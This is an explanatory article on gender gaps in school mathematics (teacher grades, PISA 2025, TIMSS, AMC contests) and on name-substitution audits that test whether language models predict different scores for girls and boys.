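# Gender gaps in school mathematics and what language models predict for girls and boys

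## How gender gaps are measured and how a language model is tested for them

A gender gap in school mathematics is the difference between boys' and girls' average results. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce gender gaps when asked to predict students' results. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave one model only students' names, and it predicted higher school mathematics scores for girls than for boys. The same model suggested lower pay for girls than for boys in a research assistant's job.

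The two answers seem at odds, and this kind of mismatch is not limited to one experiment. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for them. The error in the predicted scores depends on which real results they are compared with, since girls get slightly higher grades from teachers while boys score higher on most large international tests.

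### Grades, tests and competitions

A grade is a mark that a teacher or school gives for work over a term or year. Nearly every student gets one, from someone who has watched that student for months. Schools differ in what they count, but grades commonly include homework, class tests and participation, so they reward steady work and command of what the teacher taught. Grades also depend on how strictly the teacher marks, so an 85 from a strict teacher takes better work than an 85 from a lenient one.

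A standardised test removes that difference because all students take it and are scored under the same rules. The two best-known international tests are PISA and TIMSS. In PISA, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In TIMSS, the research association IEA tests students in grades 4 and 8 in mathematics and science. Both use samples of students chosen to represent each country. The results depend on what students can do in one sitting, on questions their own teachers did not write.

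Entry to mathematics competitions is voluntary, so a gender gap in their scores depends on which boys and girls enter as well as how well they do. The AMC 10, a US contest for students up to grade 10, is scored out of 150 and rewards speed and skill at unusual problems. It attracts students who already like mathematics or whose schools encourage them to enter.

### Measuring a gap

Take an invented class of eleven girls and eleven boys who sit the same test, marked out of 100.

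- Girls: 52, 58, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82, 88
- Boys: 44, 52, 58, 62, 65, 68, 71, 74, 78, 84, 92

| Measure | Girls | Boys | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 68 | Girls ahead by 2 |
| 10th percentile | 58 | 52 | Girls ahead by 6 |
| 90th percentile | 82 | 84 | Boys ahead by 2 |
| Standard deviation | 10.1 | 13.3 | Boys more spread out |

The difference in averages is the simplest measure, but two points on this test and two points on a contest scored out of 150 are hard to compare. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). For all 22 scores together it is 11.9, so the standardised difference is

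d = (70 − 68) / 11.9 = 0.17, with girls ahead.

Studies differ in which standard deviation they use and which group's mean they subtract from the other's. The sign of d therefore means little unless the text states which group scored higher.

Percentiles show how groups compare away from the middle. The 10th percentile is the score one tenth of the way up a group's ranking. In a group of eleven students, that is the second-lowest score, and the 90th percentile is the second highest. In this class, the girls score higher on average and at the 10th percentile, while the boys score higher at the 90th. This is possible because the boys' scores have more variability, meaning that they spread more widely around their average. One boy has the highest mark in the class and another has the lowest. Researchers often express this difference in spread as a variance ratio, the boys' squared standard deviation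 divided by the girls', which is about 1.7 here.

Who takes part can change the measured gap just as much. Suppose the three best girls and the six best boys from this class enter a competition and get the same scores as before. The girls' average is now 82.7 and the boys' 77.8, so the girls lead by almost five points.

The two groups overlap almost entirely, so even a real gap can be of very little use for predicting any one student's score. Pairing every girl with every boy gives 121 pairs. The girl has the higher score in 63 of them (52 percent), the boy in 52, and six are ties. For large groups with bell-shaped scores and equal spread, the share of area that the two curves have in common is 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the size of the gap and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The curves share about 93 percent of their area when d is 0.17, and still share 80 percent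 when d is 0.5.

### How a prompt becomes a number

When someone types a student's name into a chatbot and asks for a predicted score, the model continues the text, as it does with any prompt. On its own, it has no record of the student to look up. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the tokens around it, so that "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "money". It uses the updated lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

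The probabilities come from training, which uses trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the model step by step to make the actual next token more probable. Patterns that are common in the text become common in the output. If people tend to write certain numbers near certain kinds of names, the model's output can show the same pattern.

So for a fixed prompt there is a definite probability for every possible answer, and on models with public weights researchers can calculate it. Suppose a model spells 87 as two tokens, "8" and "7". Then

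P(87) = P("8") × P("7" after "8") × P(stop after "87").

The last factor is needed because an answer that begins with 87 might go on to become 870. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this method on models asked for a random whole number. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison. When one small Google model was asked for a number from 1 to 30, with the opening of its reply fixed in advance, it put practically all its probability on 17. A model asked for mathematics scores can also return the same figure repeatedly with no evidence for it, although that task is very different from choosing a random number.

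How the software picks a token matters too. It usually draws at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them by a setting called temperature. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, values below one favour the likeliest tokens, values above one spread the choice out, and zero always selects the likeliest. An invented case shows why this matters for gender gaps:

| Name in the prompt | Probability of 80 | Probability of 85 | Probability of 90 | Average answer |
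|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 20% | 50% | 30% | 85.5 |
| Jack | 30% | 50% | 20% | 84.5 |

Over many repeats at temperature one, Emma's average predicted score is one point higher. At temperature zero, the same model predicts 85 for both students every time. This is why researchers repeat a prompt many times, or use many names, before they report a gap.

A name alone can shift the probabilities because every later token depends on it. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied how four fairly small open models represent 470 first names. The numbers representing a name inside the model varied with the share of people with that name who are women. They then put each name into the same set of biographies and asked for the person's occupation. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified dietitians correctly more often when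 the name was feminine, and pastors more often when it was masculine. The internal numbers only partly explained these errors.

A name does not always affect a model's output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) added to a range of prompts an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, and found that the name's gender had virtually no effect on the language of the responses. Whether it affects a predicted score has to be tested.

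### Changing only the name

The usual test is a name-substitution audit, in which researchers change only the name in a prompt or application and compare the responses. The method comes from research on hiring, where discrimination is hard to identify from survey data. If two groups of workers look alike in a survey but one earns less, employers may be discriminating, or they may have seen something the survey left out.

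Researchers first tried to get round this by sending pairs of matched actors to interviews. But two people are never exactly alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems, and British researchers were using them by 1970. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They chose names that birth records showed to be distinctively White or African-American, checked that members of the public read them that way, and assigned them to résumés at random. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. A White name increased the callback rate about as much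 as eight extra years of experience did.

That study was about race. It could compare men and women properly only in sales jobs, where it found no statistically significant difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. They also acknowledged that some employers may not have noticed the names, or may have read them as a sign of something else, such as social class. Later evidence suggests that employers respond to the group more than to the particular name. In a US experiment with 76 first names, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that the race and sex associated with a name explained nearly all the variation between names in how often employers contacted applicants.

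The method is easy to apply to language models because a prompt costs far less than an application and can be run hundreds of times. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 42 prompts that asked for a number, such as an opening offer for a used bicycle or the chance of winning a chess match. It ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 responses from its main model, GPT-4. When the prompts are otherwise identical and repeated enough to average out random variation, a stable difference in the answers can only come from the names. Establishing that causal link is the main thing this kind of audit can do.

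It is less clear that the difference comes from gender, because swapping a girl's name for a boy's also changes other things. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked common first names against the vocabularies of 12 language models and found that 49.8 percent of men's names were a single token in at least one of them, compared with 25.7 percent of women's. For example, a model may process "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. The imbalance remained after they allowed for how common and how long the names were, so an audit that compares girls with boys may also be comparing whole names with split ones. Using many names does not fix this if the boys' names on the list are still more often single tokens than the girls' names.

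A test's results can also depend on how it signals gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race or gender through a name, an explicit label or earlier conversation, and also used dialect to signal race. The size of the gap between groups, and sometimes its direction, changed with the signal. Results from different lists of names agreed almost perfectly. A name audit therefore reliably measures the effect of names, but its results may not hold for other signals of gender.

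The layout of the test also affects the results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Their method reliably found the larger of the artificial gaps they had planted in some of the data, which makes the null result more believable. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to show which was larger. Anyone who puts several students' names into one prompt needs to vary their order.

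The biggest limitation of a names-only audit is that it doesn't show how a model behaves when it has more information. When Salinas and colleagues added a relevant figure to the prompt, such as the bicycle's market value, most differences between names vanished, as one would expect if a model relied on the name only when it had nothing better. Descriptive detail shrank some gaps but widened others, and it reversed the gender gap for the purchase of a house. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias on simple hiring prompts. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of women and of Black candidates.

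Whether or not a test with bare names finds a gender gap, its result therefore cannot be assumed to hold for prompts that say more about the student. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, which asked for numbers "without further context". They chose that design to isolate the effect of the name, and they point out that teachers do not grade students on names alone.

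## Teacher-given mathematics grades, where girls are slightly ahead

A predicted school score is a guess at a grade, so the natural comparison is with the marks teachers give. The main evidence on these marks comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Voyer and Voyer (2014), in *Gender Differences in Scholastic Achievement*, pooled 502 comparisons of girls' and boys' average grades. O'Dea, Lagisz and colleagues (2018), in *Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades*, took the studies from that collection that also recorded the spread of grades and added newer ones. This gave them 346 comparisons from 227 studies, covering more than 1.6 million students from first grade to postgraduate level. They included only marks that teachers gave to boys and girls who took classes together, and left out test scores and self-reported grades.

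### From a ratio to a percentage

Some of the schools graded out of 5 and others out of 100, so O'Dea and colleagues needed a measure that works on any scale. They chose the log response ratio:

lnRR = ln(girls' average ÷ boys' average)

The measure is zero when girls' and boys' averages are equal and positive when girls' average is higher. Because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, swapping them changes only its sign. Percentage differences are not symmetrical in this way, since 110 is 10 percent above 100 but 100 is about 9 percent below 110.

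Over all students and subjects, lnRR was 0.061. Undoing the logarithm gives a ratio of e^0.061 = 1.063, so the girls' average was 6.3 percent higher than the boys'. If boys average 75 out of 100, girls average 79.7.

These percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the invented class described earlier, girls averaged 70 and boys 68, a lead of 2.9 percent. If the school subtracted 40 from every mark, the averages would be 30 and 28 and the lead would be 7.1 percent, but the standardised difference would still be 0.17.

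The second measure compares how spread out the grades are. Dividing a group's standard deviation by its average gives its coefficient of variation (CV), and then

lnCVR = ln(girls' CV ÷ boys' CV),

plus a small correction for sample size. In the invented class, the girls' CV is 10.1 / 70 = 0.144 and the boys' is 13.3 / 68 = 0.196, so the girls' relative spread is 26 percent smaller. The reason for dividing by the average is that groups with higher average grades also tended to have larger standard deviations, and a raw comparison would have mixed up the two. In the real data lnCVR was −0.114, which means that girls' grades were 10.8 percent less spread out than boys'.

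### A lead of about 3 percent in mathematics

The 6.3 percent figure is a poor guide to school mathematics. It includes university students, and more than half of the comparisons used grade-point averages, which combine marks across many subjects. Among the about 500,000 school pupils, girls led by 3.1 percent in science and mathematics together and by 7.8 percent in other subjects.

O'Dea and colleagues also estimated the gap for separate school subjects. Converted to percentages in the same way, their results are:

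| School grades | Girls' average compared with boys' | Standardised difference (girls ahead) | Girls' relative spread compared with boys' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.4% higher | 0.13 | 8.9% smaller |
| Science | 2.4% higher | 0.12 | 4.1% smaller |
| Social science | 3.8% higher | 0.20 | 8.5% smaller |
| Language | 9.5% higher | 0.42 | 15.6% smaller |
| GPA | 10.3% higher | 0.44 | 14.2% smaller |

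Girls' lead in mathematics is small but clearly different from zero, while neither percentage for science is. If boys average 75 in mathematics, girls average about 77.5. The standardised difference is 0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20. If grades are bell-shaped with equal spread for both groups, a randomly chosen girl has a higher grade than a randomly chosen boy about 54 percent of the time.

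About a third of the difference in relative spread in mathematics arises because the girls' standard deviation is divided by a higher average. The standard deviation itself is roughly 6 percent smaller for girls than for boys.

O'Dea and colleagues simulated the grades of a million girls and a million boys to see what such gaps mean across a whole year group. They assumed bell-shaped distributions and took the boys' average and spread from North American schools that grade on a scale from 0 to 5. Girls' and boys' grades overlapped by 94.2 percent in science and mathematics, and by 88.2 percent in other subjects.

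The top tenth in science and mathematics contained equal numbers of girls and boys, because at that level the girls' higher average and the boys' wider spread of grades cancel out. Further up, the spread matters more, and boys are the majority at the very top. Boys' lower average and wider spread both increase their share at the bottom. These figures are estimates that assume grades follow a bell curve, not counts of students who got the best and worst marks.

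### Where and when the lead holds

North American studies supplied 70 percent of the comparisons. This matters for mathematics because Voyer and Voyer found no significant gender gap in mathematics grades outside North America, as *Sex differences of school grades in childhood and adolescence* (Oakley, Pekrun and Stoet, 2024) points out. They also found that girls had a significant lead in middle school, high school and college, but not in elementary school. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no gap, especially with fewer studies, but the 3 percent lead is best established for older North American students.

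Even in teacher-given grades, schools may differ widely. O'Dea and colleagues estimated that more than 98 percent of the variation between their results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Their average may therefore describe few schools well.

Their data run from 1931 to 2013, and they found no significant change in the girls' lead over that time. But 121 of the 215 comparisons for school pupils gave no year of study, so they had to estimate the missing years statistically. This makes the evidence for a stable lead weaker than the eighty-year span suggests.

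More recent US records show that girls have kept their lead in overall grades. According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *America's High School Graduates*, girls' GPAs were 0.18 points higher than boys' in 1990 and 0.23 points higher in 2005. Girls' lead in mathematics and science grades also grew over those years. For the class of 2019, the education magazine *District Administration* gives average GPAs of 3.23 for girls and 3.0 for boys, again a lead of about 0.23 points. These averages cover all subjects, so they don't show whether girls' lead in mathematics has held since 2005.

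The average GPA for both sexes together rose from 2.68 in 1990 to a record 3.11 in 2019. Over the last decade of that period, scores on the national grade 12 mathematics test stayed flat or fell, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *High School Graduates Earning More Credits and Better Grades Than in Past* (2022). One possible reason for the rise in grades is grade inflation, in which teachers give higher marks for the same work. Inflation can hide differences between strong students when they all receive the top mark.

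In England, girls have no such lead in mathematics. Oakley and colleagues followed 5,795 pupils born in 2000–2001 through national assessments at three ages:

| Age | Who marked the mathematics | Mathematics gap (d) | English gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Teachers, using a national framework | 0.05, boys ahead | 0.31, girls ahead |
| 11 | External examiners | 0.16, boys ahead | 0.29, girls ahead |
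| 16 | External examiners | 0.01, boys ahead | 0.41, girls ahead |

Girls' lead in English was statistically significant at every age, but in mathematics only the gap at age 11 was significant. Only the age 7 mathematics marks came from teachers, and they agree with Voyer and Voyer's results for young children and for countries outside North America. The other two sets came from examinations, though these covered material the pupils had studied at school. The sample was designed to include extra pupils from poorer areas and areas with large ethnic minorities, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not hold for England as a whole.

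Across all subjects, 73.7 percent of girls' entries for GCSEs, the examinations that pupils take at 16, earned at least a grade 4 in 2026, compared with 67.8 percent of boys' entries (Education Policy Institute, 2026). This was the smallest gap since 1989 (Dunford, 2026). Girls had their lowest pass rate since 2008, and boys had their highest since 2015. The overall gap is a poor guide to who is ahead in mathematics, because girls' advantage in English is much larger than any gap in mathematics.

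### Greater male variability and technical careers

Men hold most jobs in science and technology, although girls' grades in the relevant school subjects are at least as good as boys'. One proposed explanation is the greater male variability hypothesis, which holds that boys' abilities vary more than girls'. If so, there will be more boys than girls at both extremes even when the averages are equal, and if technical careers require ability above some high threshold, more men than women will qualify.

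The strength of this argument depends on how high the threshold is. Suppose girls and boys have the same average and the boys' standard deviation is 10 percent larger, somewhat more than the mathematics grades imply. Then there are about 1.5 boys for every girl among students who score at least two of the girls' standard deviations above the average, and 2.4 among those who score at least three above it. If the girls' average is instead higher than the boys' by 0.13 of the girls' standard deviation, these ratios fall to 1.1 and 1.6.

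Boys' marks are more spread out from first grade on, which supports the starting point of the hypothesis, but the grades fit the rest of it poorly. O'Dea and colleagues expected the difference in spread to be largest in science and mathematics, where men later predominate, but it was smaller there. Girls' grades were 7.6 percent less spread out than boys' in those subjects and 13.3 percent less in others. The simulated top tenth had equal numbers of girls and boys, so the spread of grades could produce a large majority of men only in technical careers that required much rarer ability than that. O'Dea and colleagues point out that such careers are not restricted to the exceptionally talented.

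Grades could still miss a gender difference at the very top. If a school gives the same A to the best 1 percent of students and the best 0.1 percent, its records cannot show whether boys outnumber girls in the smaller group. O'Dea and colleagues found no strong sign of this ceiling effect in their data, but said it might explain why the difference in spread looked smaller in science and mathematics. More boys than girls do score at the top of tests designed to separate exceptional students. But women's share of jobs in some mathematics-heavy occupations is much smaller than girls' share of the top 1 percent on mathematics tests.

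Students' choices in Britain also differ more by gender than their grades do. In the group that Oakley and colleagues studied, 4.8 percent of boys and 3.7 percent of girls reached the highest level in mathematics at 16, which made boys 1.3 times as likely to reach it. Students who stay on can then take mathematics as an A-level, a specialised course that usually ends at 18. In 2026, 72,619 boys and 42,761 girls across the UK did so, or 1.7 boys for every girl, according to National Numeracy's *A-level results 2026* (2026). The two sets of figures come from different years, and the second covers the whole UK. But even if only students at the highest level had taken A-level mathematics, the gap in grades would not explain so many more boys.

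Students may instead be comparing their own results in different subjects. O'Dea and colleagues compared grades in science and mathematics with grades in other subjects for 30 groups of pupils. Girls' average grades were 6.7 percent lower in science and mathematics, while boys' showed no significant difference. A girl with the same mathematics grade as a boy may therefore have a stronger alternative in languages or the humanities, and a good reason to choose it. But these are group averages, and the data don't include the students' later career choices, so they cannot show how often girls decide this way.

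## Mathematics tests and competitions, where boys are ahead

In PISA 2025, the most recent large international test, boys lead in mathematics by about as much as girls lead in teachers' grades. More than 760,000 15-year-olds took the test, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. Across OECD countries, boys averaged 470 points in mathematics and girls 456, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports a gap of 13 points, calculated from unrounded averages.

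Unlike a school grade, PISA measures how well students solve problems from everyday life, work or science, and its questions do not follow any country's curriculum. In most countries students take the test on a computer, and later questions depend on their answers to earlier ones. The OECD set the mathematics scale in 2003 so that scores across its member countries had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. That average has since fallen to 463, the lowest so far.

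The size of the gap depends on which students one compares. The OECD gives these differences for PISA 2025, in points:

| Subject | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Girls ahead by 40 | Girls ahead by 30 | Girls ahead by 19 |
| Science | Girls ahead by 12 | Girls ahead by 1 | Boys ahead by 10 |
| Mathematics | Boys ahead by 3 | Boys ahead by 13 | Boys ahead by 24 |

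Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the gender gap shifts towards boys by 21 or 22 points in all three subjects, so boys' scores are more spread out than girls' by almost the same amount in each. The gender gap in mathematics therefore differs from the gap in reading on average, but the difference in spread is nearly the same. In teachers' grades, by contrast, the difference in spread was smaller in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

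The OECD estimates that students of about 15 gain roughly 20 points in a year of schooling, and the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* applies the same figure to all three subjects. Boys would then be about two thirds of a school year ahead in mathematics, and girls a year and a half ahead in reading. The OECD advises caution with this conversion. It would put girls at the 90th percentile in mathematics more than eleven years of schooling ahead of girls of the same age at the 10th, because they score 233 points more. A year's progress at 15 is small compared with the differences between students, so gaps sound larger in school years than in standard deviations.

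### What a 13-point gap means for two students

To compare the 13 points with the gap in grades, one needs the standard deviation of the mathematics scores. The percentiles give a good estimate. The Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment's *PISA 2025* (2026), the national report for England, lists them by gender for the OECD as a whole: 340 and 572 for girls, 343 and 596 for boys. In a bell curve the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is therefore about 91 points for girls, 99 for boys and 95 for everyone together, and

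d = 13 / 95 = 0.14, with boys ahead.

In *PISA 2025 Performance report for Ireland*, Karakolidis et al. (2026) use a quicker method, treating the standard deviation as 100, which makes 13 points a d of 0.13. By either method, the gap is about as large as girls' lead of 0.13 in teacher-given mathematics grades. Karakolidis et al. also warn that the PISA database has had several small corrections, which particularly affect results by gender, so the figures may still change slightly.

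Now pick one boy and one girl at random. If scores are bell-shaped, the difference between the two also follows a bell curve. It centres on 13 points and has a standard deviation of √(91² + 99²) = 134. The chance that the boy has the higher score is then

Φ(13 / 134) = Φ(0.097) = 0.54.

If a boy and a girl are picked at random, the boy has the higher score in 54 percent of cases and the girl in 46 percent. Allowing for the difference in spread, the boys' and girls' score distributions overlap by about 94 percent.

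Gender accounts for about 0.5 percent of the variance in students' scores. If every girl scored the girls' average and every boy scored the boys' average, with equal numbers of each, every student would be 6.5 points from the overall average and the variance would be 6.5² = 42. The actual variance is 95² = 9,025, and 42 / 9,025 is about 0.5 percent. The rest of the variance is among girls and among boys. For comparison, the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment reports that students' socio-economic status explains 12 percent of the variance in mathematics across OECD countries.

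### How the gap differs between countries and over time

Boys' lead in mathematics has more than doubled since 2018 in the 35 OECD countries with results for every recent round. The figures below are boys' averages minus girls', in points:

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average (35 countries) | 7 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| England | 12 | 13 | 15 | 26 |
| Canada | 9 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
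| Australia | 6 (not significant) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Ireland | 16 | 6 (not significant) | 13 | 17 |
| Singapore | 0 (not significant) | 4 (not significant) | 12 | 10 |

On average, girls' scores fell 25 points between 2015 and 2025 and boys' fell 19, which widened the gap. The change in the average since 2022 does not reflect a change in most countries. Of 75 countries and economies with comparable results, 61 had no significant change in the gap over those three years, and it narrowed in five, including Finland and Serbia. In Serbia it nearly disappeared because boys' scores fell more than girls'.

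England now has one of the largest gaps in PISA's upper half. Boys there averaged 504 and girls 478, a difference of 26 points, or a d of about 0.25 by the same method as before. Since 2015, girls' average has fallen by 9 points and boys' has risen by 4. Neither change is statistically significant, but the widening of the gap is. This can happen because uncertainty about whether the tests in two rounds were equally hard affects girls and boys alike, so it cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The increase from 15 points in 2022 to 26 in 2025 was not significant, so the rise over the decade is better established than a sudden change in the last three years.

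Low participation complicates some of these comparisons. Ireland missed the required response rate in 2022, and Karakolidis et al. report that the absence of these students raised the country's average, more for boys than for girls. Ireland's real gap in 2022 was therefore probably a little below 13 points. The trend in other parts of the United Kingdom looks different from England's. Scottish boys led by 16 points in both 2006 and 2025, although both groups' averages fell by 39 points over that period. In Northern Ireland boys averaged 478 and girls 469, which was not a significant difference.

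Girls were not significantly ahead in any country with a mathematics average above 440. Five of these countries had no significant gap: Slovenia, where girls scored 3 points higher, and Taiwan, Croatia, Sweden and Finland, where boys scored 1 or 2 points higher. Among the strongest students, those at the 90th percentile, the OECD found that girls outscored boys only in the Palestinian Authority.

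The countries without a mathematics gap tend to have a very large reading gap, which becomes clear when the two subjects stand side by side:

| PISA 2025 | Girls' lead in reading | Boys' lead in mathematics | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 52 | −3 (girls ahead) | 49 |
| Finland | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| Taiwan | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| OECD average | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| United States | 24 | 24 | 48 |
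| England | 11 | 26 | 37 |
| Four Chinese regions | 7 | 21 | 28 |

The last column shows how much better girls do in reading than in mathematics, relative to boys. It is the same in Finland, which has practically no mathematics gap, and the United States, which has one of the largest. This is because Finnish girls do better relative to boys than American girls in both subjects, by about the same amount. A small mathematics gap therefore does not mean that girls and boys have the same profile of strengths. In both countries, reading is girls' stronger subject relative to boys, which matters for the argument that girls with good mathematics grades often have an even better alternative.

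### The United States

The 24-point gap in the United States was larger than the gap in any other country with a mathematics average above 440 except England. By the rule that 100 points is one standard deviation, the US gap is a d of 0.24. Neither the US nor the Canadian sample met all of PISA's standards, so both countries' figures need some caution.

North America is also where girls' lead in mathematics grades is best established, so grades and tests conflict most sharply there. But the dates do not match well. The grade studies end in 2013, and Canada's test gap was only 9 points in 2015.

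Older American research by the economists Fryer and Levitt found that girls and boys start school with equal results in mathematics, but that girls fall behind by more than 0.2 standard deviations over the first six years. Ellison and Swanson (2018), who cite this work in *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, describe the average gap at the end of high school as small and much narrower than some decades earlier. They were writing before the gap in PISA results recently widened.

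### Younger students in TIMSS

TIMSS shows boys ahead in mathematics in most countries by the fourth year of school. In *Average Achievement for Girls and Boys (Grade 4)*, von Davier, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) compared TIMSS 2023 mathematics results in 58 countries. Boys had a significantly higher average in 40 countries and girls in one, while 17 had no significant gap. Differences of about 10 points or more were usually significant and smaller ones usually were not, so some of the 17 may well have small gaps that the samples could not detect. Von Davier and colleagues also point out that a significant gap may be too small to matter in practice.

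The number of countries with a gap grew between 2019 and 2023. *Trends in Achievement for Girls and Boys (Grade 4)* reports that 14 countries with no significant gap in 2019 had one in favour of boys in 2023. In three countries, the gap was significant in 2019 but not in 2023.

Counts like these can exaggerate a change, because a gap that grows from 8 points to 11 may become statistically significant even if the growth is due to chance. But if the gaps had only fluctuated, about as many countries should have lost a significant gap as gained one, and the split was 14 to 3. PISA, which tested different students with different questions, also shows the gap widening over roughly the same years. Over the longer run, von Davier and colleagues describe the gap in most countries as fairly stable.

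Some countries tested the same students again a year later. The results can show whether girls fall further behind as they move up the school, which comparing separate age groups cannot do reliably. In TIMSS's *Mathematics Achievement for Girls and Boys in Grades 4 and 5*, girls and boys progressed at about the same rate in every participating country. Boys were ahead in most of these countries in both years, so their lead must have arisen before the end of grade 4.

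TIMSS's *Mathematics Achievement for Girls and Boys in Grades 8 and 9* describes the follow-up of older students, which covers only three countries. Swedish boys were 6 points ahead in grade 8, but girls then made more progress, and by grade 9 there was no significant gap. Korean girls also progressed slightly more than boys, with no significant gap in either year. In Jordan, girls averaged 10 points more than boys in both grades. That was the largest difference, but the estimate has a standard error of 7.2 points, so the gap would have to reach about 14 points to be significant.

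Three countries are too few to establish a general pattern for grade 8, but their results show that boys' lead on the test does not always widen in adolescence. It may even be absent at an age when girls, at least in North America, already have a clear lead in school grades. In grade 4, by contrast, boys lead on the test in most countries, and girls do not yet have a clear lead in school grades.

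### Why the imbalance grows towards the top

Even with a gap of only 13 points, boys are a clear majority of the best students. Across OECD countries, 10 percent of boys and 6 percent of girls reached one of the top two PISA levels in mathematics, or about 1.7 boys for every girl. In England the shares were 17 and 10 percent. No country had a larger share of girls than boys at these levels. At the other end, 36 percent of girls and 33 percent of boys fell below Level 2, which the OECD regards as the minimum for taking part fully in society.

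Boys' higher average and their wider spread both contribute to this majority, and a simple model can separate them. Assume that both groups' scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 456 and a standard deviation of 91 for girls, and 469 and 99 for boys. The share of a group that scores above a cut-off t is then

Φ((average − t) / standard deviation).

For a cut-off of 700, this gives Φ(−244/91) = 0.37 percent of girls and Φ(−231/99) = 0.98 percent of boys, or 2.7 boys for every girl. Repeating the calculation twice shows what each cause contributes, once with the 13-point gap but the same spread for both groups, and once with the two different spreads but the same average.

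| Score above | Girls | Boys | Boys per girl | Boys per girl with only the gap in averages | Boys per girl with only the wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 700 | 0.37% | 0.98% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 800 | 0.008% | 0.041% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The two causes matter about equally at 600 points, but the spread matters much more at 800. A bell curve falls away faster and faster farther from the middle, so the share of students above a cut-off depends on how many standard deviations it is from the average. A score of 800 is 3.8 standard deviations above the average for girls, but only 3.3 for boys.

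The first row fits the real results quite well. The last row is an extrapolation, since fewer than one student in 4,000 would score so high, and scores may not follow a bell curve that far out. The model also uses averages over many countries with different gaps, and it does not explain why boys' scores are more spread out.

Under the same model, there are more boys than girls at the very bottom. Boys' higher average still puts them 3 points ahead at the 10th percentile, but below about 308 points, where roughly 5 percent of students score, their wider spread outweighs it.

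In the top tenth, the model gives about three boys for every two girls, where the simulation of teachers' grades had equal numbers.

### The AMC 10 and AMC 12

PISA has too few very hard questions, and too few students at the extreme, to say much about the best one in a thousand. Competitions can. The AMC 10 has a companion for students up to grade 12, the AMC 12, with the same maximum score. Each has 25 multiple-choice questions, and both come from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), a professional society. The MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000* give averages by gender:

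| Contest in 2000 | Girls | Girls' average | Boys | Boys' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 49,288 | 60.8 | 52,836 | 67.5 |
| AMC 12 | 71,272 | 61.0 | 89,965 | 67.9 |

Boys' average score on the AMC 10 was 6.7 points, or 11 percent, higher than girls'. The average for all participants, including those who did not state their gender, was 64.2 out of 150, or 43 percent of the available points. That would be a low score at school, but it is ordinary on the AMC 10, which has to be hard enough to distinguish between students who would all get full marks on a school test.

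Ellison and Swanson had the individual scores for 1999 to 2007. They converted the different contests to the scale of the AMC 12, on which an AMC 10 score counts for about seven eighths of its face value. Their yearly averages show how the gap develops through high school:

| | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Girls taking part | 18,984 | 23,294 |
| Boys taking part | 21,067 | 31,391 |
| Girls' average | 56.8 | 69.1 |
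| Boys' average | 61.7 | 76.0 |
| Girls scoring 100 or more | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Boys scoring 100 or more | 2.5% | 11.3% |

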